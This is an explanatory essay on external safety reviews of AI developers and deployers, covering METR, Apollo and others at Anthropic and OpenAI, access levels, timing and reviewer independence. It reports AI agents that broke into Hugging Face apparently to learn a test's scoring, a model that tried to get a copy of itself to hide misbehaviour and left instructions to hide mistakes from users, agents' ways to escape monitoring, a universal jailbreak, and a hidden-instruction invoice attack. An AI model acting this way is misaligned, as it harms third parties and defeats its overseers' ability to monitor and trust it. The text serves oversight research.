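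CAISI, a government institute, got a similar result when it attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining two software flaws with agent hijacking. This case is more useful to a deployer than the other because it concerned a product rather than an internal safeguard. An insurer's assistant that reads customers' documents and can issue refunds also combines ordinary software with a model that strangers can influence. The insurer's security staff probably know the software side well and the model side much less, so the insurer should look for a reviewer who is strong on models and can work on both together.

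### A disputed warning threshold

Some reviewers look for errors in a company's reasoning instead of its software. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. One section deals with automated R&D, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems. The worry is that this could speed up progress until safety work no longer keeps pace.

Anthropic rated this risk "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), partly because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic also wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

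For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These two judgements are compatible. The threshold is meant to give early warning, so a model can pass it while the risk is still small. METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's warning should already have been triggered, which is a much weaker claim than saying Anthropic was wrong.

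METR criticised the published text more firmly, concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). There are at least two possible reasons. Anthropic's staff may have underestimated the acceleration themselves, which is the kind of error we would expect from the argument about blind spots. Or they may have known about it and left the evidence out of the public version to protect trade secrets, a publishing decision that more testing would not correct. In either case, someone with only the public report could not have discovered the understatement.

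In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and question framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

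Six months later, METR estimated that roughly this was happening. An outsider's objection is better evidence when later events confirm it than when it only sounded reasonable at the time. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than METR had made the later estimate.

### Measuring progress at Anthropic

That estimate came from a review that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it and held some fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. That is about 28 person-weeks, compared with roughly six for the OpenAI pilot. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow the improvement.

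The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Access affected this result. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed much, apart from one jump. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because METR had data on newer models.

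METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, that is 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models at around 1.2 times the old rate. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

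The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more precise than it is. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

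METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work, because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Another of METR's doubts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

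In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

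This review may not have told Anthropic much it didn't already know. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR also used Anthropic's index and data, and two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. This probably made the work better informed, but it also made METR more like the outsider in the top row of the table. If Anthropic had recorded its benchmark scores wrongly, METR might well have repeated the mistake.

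The review mostly benefited people outside Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and may have wanted to look fast to investors and careful to regulators, so its own figure would have been hard to interpret whether it was high or low. METR's unpaid work largely avoids that problem, though METR depends on donations and could benefit from the attention an alarming result attracts. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. Readers still have to take a good deal on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

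### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in after the harm was done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published its findings on 26 August, so its investigation lasted about five weeks at most. It studied how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

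METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, OpenAI could not have removed the motive just by storing the answers somewhere else, and any test with a hidden scoring method might provoke the same behaviour.

METR's work is weak evidence that outside reviewers catch problems a company's own staff miss. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so it is hard to tell who worked out what first. The company that the agents had broken into exposed the attack, and it was a different kind of outsider from METR. METR's work was more like an accident investigation, which can prevent the next accident if someone acts on the findings.

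### Objections

These cases are a selected sample. Anthropic and OpenAI invited the reviewers, and a company that expected a humiliating result could have invited nobody. Reviews that find nothing also attract less attention than reviews that find a flaw. But these cases could also understate what reviewers found, since the worst weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring may appear only in the 61 pages that OpenAI received.

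One well-documented case is enough to show that outsiders can find something important that insiders had missed, and the OpenAI pilot comes close to that. Estimating how often this happens would require a list of all reviews, including those that found nothing. METR publishes its less dramatic results too, such as its agreement with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, so its record is more informative than a vendor's collection of success stories. But METR is a single organisation with unusual expertise and access, and it took part in all four of the exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic. A deployer who hires a commercial red team for two weeks should not assume that the team will do as well.

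A more serious objection is that none of these exercises had a comparison group. They show that reviewers found problems, but not that reviewed companies later had fewer incidents than other companies, or fewer than they would have had without review. For instance, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to escape monitoring, but nobody knows whether an agent would ever have used it. The reviewers' reports improve on the surveys by giving examples of what review finds rather than opinions about whether it works, but they still don't measure how much harm it prevents.

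Comparing reviewed and unreviewed frontier developers would be difficult even with full data. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which leaves hardly any leading American companies to serve as the unreviewed group. Chinese developers could fill that role in theory, but they differ from American ones in the laws they operate under, their security and how much they disclose, so if they reported fewer incidents, that might only reflect less disclosure.

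Critics can also point to serious incidents at companies that already used outside testers. OpenAI took part in the pilot in February and March, which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. On 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told the evaluators about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) also noted a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions, and observed the model reasoning about its test environment.

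Outsiders had described the general type of behaviour before the attack, partly from OpenAI's own reports, and the attack still happened, so identifying a danger is not enough to prevent it. The reviews may still have helped, because we can't observe how many attacks there would have been without them. For the same reason, a period without attacks doesn't show that external review works.

Another incident occurred at Anthropic, which uses classifiers, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is. Outside reviewers were examining Anthropic during part of that time, but METR's pilot concerned a different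 problem, agents that might escape the company's control. A reviewer who had asked for logs showing that the filter ran on every kind of traffic might have found the gap in a day.

A supplier may truthfully say that it "works with external testers" even if nobody has checked the one safeguard a buyer depends on. Buyers would do better to ask which safeguards an outsider has examined, and when.

The last objection is that insiders may relax when they know someone else will check their work. None of the exercises measured this. OpenAI did expand its monitoring while METR and Redwood were examining it. But the review may have had nothing to do with the expansion, because OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company.

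The earlier numbers give some idea of how bad the problem would have to be for a review to do more harm than good. If the insiders, expecting a review, catch 60 flaws instead of 70, the extra 10 they let through are flaws they could normally find, so an outsider who thinks like them can find most of those too. At this outsider's usual rate of 54 in 70, the review catches about 8 of the 10, leaving 26 flaws in the system instead of 24. That is still fewer than the 30 that would remain with diligent insiders and no review. The insiders would have to let through about 26 extra flaws before the system ended up with more flaws than it would have had without this outsider's review.

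The calculation looks much worse if the review covers only part of the system, as most do. Suppose an outsider who works differently from the insiders examines a fifth of the system, where the insiders missed 6 flaws, and finds 3 of them. If the insiders feel reassured and miss 5 more flaws across the whole system, about 4 of those will be in parts the outsider never sees. That leaves 31 or 32 flaws in total, slightly more than the 30 there would be with no review. A company can watch for this by counting the flaws its own testers find in the months before and after a review, including in the parts the reviewer did not examine.

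## Deciding what is reviewed and what access the reviewer gets

A reviewer cannot test whether an AI system is "safe", because people mean different harms by the word and tolerate different amounts of each. The client has to start with specific claims that could turn out to be false, and those claims determine what the reviewer needs to see. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining whatever is most legible instead of most risky. A company may be tempted to start with what it is comfortable showing and choose the claims to fit.

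### Turning a vague aim into claims

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is a good example. Its vague aim might be to find out whether OpenAI's models are under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms, under which Apollo will assess four narrower claims about scheming, or "subversion":

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
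- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. A single log of a model disabling a monitor would refute the claim about internal use. To check the claim about training, Apollo can look for cases where a model earned a higher score by deceiving someone. Apollo can never prove the claim about red-teaming and can only try hard to disprove it. The claim about detectable reasoning supports the others, because logs that show no subversion are weak evidence if subversion would not have shown up in them.

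Even these claims leave room for argument. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users. Someone could call that subversion, or say that it deceives users but leaves the developers' control intact. It is much better to settle borderline cases like this in writing before testing starts, because afterwards each side will know which interpretation favors it.

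A precise scope can also be too narrow. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can use a narrow scope to technically keep a promise while leaving the serious risks unexamined. They want auditors to choose their own measures and be free to adjust the scope as they learn more. A client with a fixed budget could get some of this flexibility by reserving perhaps a fifth of the reviewer's time for whatever the reviewer thinks is worth pursuing.

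### A worked example for a deployer

Suppose the insurer's assistant can look up customer records, read documents that customers upload, and issue refunds of up to $200. The insurer might ask a reviewer to check five claims.

| Claim | One way it could fail | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A customer cannot obtain anyone else's records | The assistant accepts a false story about who is asking | Test accounts, the lookup tool's code, database permissions |
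| Text in an uploaded document cannot make the assistant act | A repair invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund | Permission to upload files, a list of the assistant's tools |
| No refund above $200 goes out without staff approval | A customer obtains five refunds of $150 for one complaint | The refund tool and a dummy payment system |
| The assistant describes flood cover correctly | It retrieves last year's policy document | The document store, and questions with agreed answers |
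| Staff can trace every record the assistant opened | The log omits failed or repeated lookups | The logs, and an employee who searches them |

Permissions probably matter most for the claim about records. If the assistant uses a database account that can read every customer's file, only the model's behaviour prevents a stranger from seeing those files. The reviewer can try a thousand prompts and still miss one that exposes them. If the database itself rejects any request that doesn't match the logged-in customer, the reviewer can read the code, test it, and be fairly confident that the files are protected whatever the model outputs. A reviewer who can only use the chat window can't tell which design is in place.

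The scope should therefore list the exact model version, the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the model's tools, the data it can reach and its permissions. It should also include settings that are easy to forget, such as filters, memory, rate limits and any rules that send some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues list these among the settings that can change a system's behaviour.

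The insurer also has to write down what the review leaves out. These exclusions would include how the supplier trained the model, how well the supplier protects it, the insurer's telephone line, and any chatbots that staff use on their own initiative. It helps to record who, if anyone, has checked each excluded item. Otherwise a director reading the report a year later may assume the reviewer did.

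The reviewer should attack a copy of the system filled with invented customer records, so that a successful attack doesn't expose anyone's real file. The copy must have the same settings as the live system, and someone should compare the two when testing starts and when it ends.

Explaining the system to the reviewer before testing also helps. OpenAI says early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the CAISI team understand the architecture before it attacked the released product. A briefing need not make the test unrealistic. Criminals don't get one, but they can spend months working out what an engineer could explain in an afternoon, whereas the client has to pay for the reviewer's time.

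### Model, system and organisation

A reviewer can examine a model, the whole system built around it, or the organisation that runs the system. All three are legitimate subjects, but it is a mistake to present a finding about one as a finding about another. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it happens.

A company with many systems may show the reviewer the best-behaved one. Besides their public products, frontier developers run research models, previews for partners, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with broader permissions than any public product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of one of OpenAI's own tests, so even a thorough review of ChatGPT would not have covered them.

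A system can also change after the review. If the insurer has its assistant reviewed in February and starts letting it change customers' bank details in March, the review no longer describes the assistant that customers use, even though the model is the same.

Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help someone who splits the same task across several. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls, so a review of the model alone can make a product look more dangerous than it is.

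Lastly, a company with a well-defended product may still protect its secrets badly. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) can run it without the filters that a product review tested.

Some reviews cover whole companies. For its exercise in February and March 2026, METR asked each participating developer for access to its most capable internal models and for information on how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, independently of product launches. This schedule suits risks inside the company, which can arise without a launch.

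### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two reviews of the same organisation can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to describe this difference. The table summarises what an auditor needs at each level, what they can detect, and what they still take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it assumes or can't detect |
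|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off, plus written reasoning, selected documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Takes the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence, favourable results picked out of a larger set, policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | Assumes that samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
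| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Assumes that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Could still miss evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

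The assurance level describes how certain the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" has told customers how thorough the audit was, but they still need to read its findings.

The two lower levels differ largely in whose evidence the auditor uses. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no sign that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests, check from the records that staff followed the release procedure, and confirm that the model under test is the one customers get. These checks would probably reveal carelessness but might well miss a deliberate attempt to deceive the auditor.

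Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this group could be defined as companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available. In January they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

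They also estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. These estimates are for frontier developers, and an insurer would need a much smaller audit. The insurer can still use the idea behind the levels by asking its reviewer to list everything they accepted without checking.

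### What each kind of access makes detectable

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it lets the reviewer see how the actual system behaves and try new inputs. Black-box access also works on any model, however its developer built it, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. An auditor who had only documents would be worse off, because documents can describe a system that doesn't exist.

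*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this minimum is too low. Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs can miss rare failures. Suppose one input in 100,000 makes a model do something dangerous. A reviewer who sends 20,000 varied inputs has only about an 18% chance of seeing it happen, but in a product that handles a million messages a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Clever attackers find failures more often than random inputs do, but they still have to guess what is happening inside the model.

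These two positions are compatible, because only some claims need more than black-box access to check. Asking the assistant questions is probably the best way to test the insurer's claim about flood cover, but black-box access is clearly inadequate for testing a claim that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

When a model refuses to help with a weapon, a black-box tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or is blocked by a filter. Testing a version without safeguards separates these possibilities and shows roughly the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary for putting an upper limit on a system's risk. The reviewer also needs the version with safeguards, since that is what most attackers will face.

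A model's written reasoning can show why it did something. Apollo Research could not see this reasoning when it tested OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024, so it had to ask the model for summaries. OpenAI warned that it was unclear whether the summaries were faithful. Such summaries are weak evidence in an investigation of deception, because the model being investigated writes them. Access has since improved. Some outside testers could read GPT-5's reasoning in 2025, and every developer in METR's early 2026 exercise provided its models' raw reasoning. This access will remain useful only as long as models keep reasoning in text that people can follow.

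Access to weights and internals lets a reviewer calculate which changes to an input push a model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The reviewer can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. The group that later became METR asked for this in 2023, after testing GPT-4. It said it would need to retrain the model itself, and test the final version, before it could reliably judge the risk (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). A deployer can give its reviewer such access only if the deployer uses a model whose weights are public.

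Reviewers can learn things from training data and records that they can't learn by testing the finished model. If a developer noticed a model cheating and trained it to stop, a later test may find no cheating, either because the model became honest or because it learned to cheat where nobody looks. With records of what the developer changed and when, the reviewer at least knows where to search. Internal documents also let a reviewer check a company's reasoning, as METR did when it faulted Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026.

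Interviews give reviewers information that nobody wrote down. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from key employees. It is easier to hold a company to written answers, but several people may have polished them. In conversation, an engineer may mention that the team skips a check when it is in a hurry. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "tell you what you're missing", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

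### Time

Reviewers gain little from access without time to use it, a problem that they and commentators have repeatedly complained about. In March 2023, the testers of GPT-4 had not received the final version. By July 2025, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

The problem came back in April 2026 with GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert red-teaming, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of harmful requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not verify the final safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may have worked, but the public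 had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it did. A client can avoid this by booking the retest along with the test and leaving time for it in the launch schedule.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned to give the outside investigators two days on site. They ended up with six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported. Had they left after two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records. According to Mother Jones, they also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

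A short review can still work if it covers a single safeguard, though it can show very little about a whole company. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

The newest agreements allow much more time. If Apollo's six people work full time at OpenAI for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks there, compared with roughly six for the METR and Redwood pilot of July and August. Whether this is enough depends on the question. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said of the METR team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.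 He is probably right if the aim is to cover everything, which is one more reason to decide first which claims to review.

### Access under the 2026 agreements

Under the agreements they announced in autumn 2026, Anthropic gave one reviewer broad access and is sorting the others into tiers, while OpenAI gave four reviewers separate tasks, with access suited to each task.

Anthropic has three tiers of external reviewers, as CNA reported. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations, those in the second get more information, and those in the third get access resembling an employee's. Reviewers above the first tier also have broader rights to publish. METR is the only reviewer in the third tier. Anthropic's employees may share information, except for a few excluded categories, with METR's six people as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic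 concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

| Reviewer | Task | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Company computers, office space, and internal systems roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | First tier | Narrow scope, which Anthropic may widen later |
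| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses which staff take part and may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
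| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all of them in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Neither company has defined "deep" |

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Faculty's terms at Anthropic were still under discussion in October.

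On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics said that the November agreements fell well short of that pledge. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Von Arx said that only two of the four reviewers seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could see staff conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

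OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded reviews and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said reviewers may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's substantial list of what reviewers can receive, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving reviewers access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

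The critics are right about the promise. OpenAI's employees can presumably message a colleague without asking the company first, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, though he is also glad that credible reviewers are doing valuable work that OpenAI accepted voluntarily.

The importance of this shortfall is less clear. Transluce can probably find gaps in a set of tests without reading everyone's messages. Narrow access is most harmful when reviewers don't know what to ask for, such as a problem that engineers have joked about for months but that appears in no document. METR is much more likely to come across such a problem at Anthropic than any of the four reviewers is at OpenAI.

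On access alone, METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. It has some features of AAL-3, such as broad access to internal systems, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything, including the architecture. Apollo's review perhaps reaches AAL-2, but only on a single topic.

### The secrecy objection

Companies have legitimate reasons for limiting access. A frontier developer's training methods would be valuable to its rivals, and evaluators often work with several developers. Some safety information is dangerous, such as a list of prompts that defeat a bioweapons filter. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls can restrict what a company may show and to whom.

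Deciding what a reviewer can see is difficult because trade secrets and safety evidence overlap. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture because METR's people may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can matter for safety because, for example, it may determine whether a model reasons in words that a monitor can read or in numbers that nobody can read.

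Other industries have found ways to show outsiders confidential information without letting them take it away. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", who see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Similarly, METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. For the summer pilot, OpenAI relied on escorts and devices that stayed in the building. Software may eventually help too. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the developer's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

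These measures address most of the concern about stolen files, but they do less about what reviewers remember. A reviewer who learns a useful training trick at one company will still know it when visiting the next. The Indian Express reported two further ideas under discussion in October: barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another simultaneously, and having company employees watch the embedded team at work. The first seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would further limit the choice of reviewers when so few are qualified. METR, for example, could not hold agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The second would protect secrets but weaken the interviews, since few employees will criticise their manager's decisions in front of a colleague who is taking notes.

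When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In practice this requires a record, so the client and the reviewer can list every request for access, the company's answer and its reason, and mark each refusal as a gap in the evidence.

The same applies to the insurer, on a smaller scale. It has to consider privacy before giving a testing firm real customer files, but it can supply invented ones, lend the reviewer a laptop, and keep the source code on its own machines. If it still refuses a request after that, confidentiality is probably not the reason.

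### The dismissals at OpenAI and contact with staff

Interviews depend on employees feeling free to talk, and events at OpenAI have made that harder to assume. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were all safety researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

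The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports the accounts the three researchers gave on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that employees would now conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

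OpenAI answered the next day in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but it did not say what the further breach was. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but none of them had seen the evidence.

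Outsiders can't tell which account is right. On OpenAI's account, three experienced people who dealt with reviewers misjudged or ignored what they were allowed to share, while on the researchers' account, OpenAI punished people for cooperating. The difference may not matter much for a review, because in both cases an employee who gets a question from a reviewer now has good reason to say as little as possible.

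This makes OpenAI's approved lists look slightly better, since an employee on the list at least knows that the company has authorised the conversation. But the list doesn't help an employee who has noticed a problem and isn't on it, because that person can only reach the reviewer with OpenAI's knowledge. The day before Anthropic's announcement in October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help these employees most.

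Any client can deal with this before a review begins. The insurer could write to everyone who works on the assistant, telling them what they may discuss with the reviewer, which few subjects are off limits, and that nobody will suffer for an honest answer. The reviewer should be able to choose whom to interview, without a manager in the room, and should have an address where staff can write privately. If an employee shares too much by mistake, the contract should require the reviewer to delete the material and report it, rather than leave the employee to find out afterwards what was off limits.

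## Choosing and paying the reviewer

In most commercial reviews, the company under examination chooses the reviewer and agrees on the fee, and it can hire someone else next time. This can influence a report even if nobody offers a bribe. For example, a small firm might make $50,000 in profit on each annual review and usually have a 90% chance of keeping a client for another year. Each renewal would then be worth about $500,000 to the firm in the long run, because it brings the chance of further renewals. If a harsh report lowered the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the firm would lose an average of $150,000 (30% of $500,000), which is three times its profit on the review.

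These figures are made up, and most reviewers would never do this calculation. But a reviewer makes many close calls, such as whether a flaw is severe or moderate, and it is easy to give a good client the benefit of the doubt each time.

### Ties other than the fee

Reviewers who refuse the fee can still have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some reviewers are likely to come from AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. A reviewer gains from a mild report if they hold shares in the company under review, or from a harsh one if the shares are in a rival. Reviewers may also hope for a job at a company they examine, much as regulators sometimes move to firms they once oversaw.

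Dependence on the company's goodwill is probably the hardest kind of dependence for a reviewer to end. METR could use donations to pay for the released models it now gets for free, but nobody can buy access to unreleased models. METR therefore comes closer to meeting Anthropic's standard for evaluators on financial independence than on operational independence.

This dependence can affect what a reviewer writes. In its report on the February and March pilot with four developers, METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. One commenter took a footnote in the report to mean that METR had also held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. Even if everything in the report is true, it lacks the comparison that a business choosing between two of those developers would most want.

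Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio's experience supports his claim. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its evaluation and disclosed the shortfall.

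AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and also covers conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry and to a small circle of donors. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Brundage and colleagues give his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that helps fund AVERI, the institute that promotes audits.

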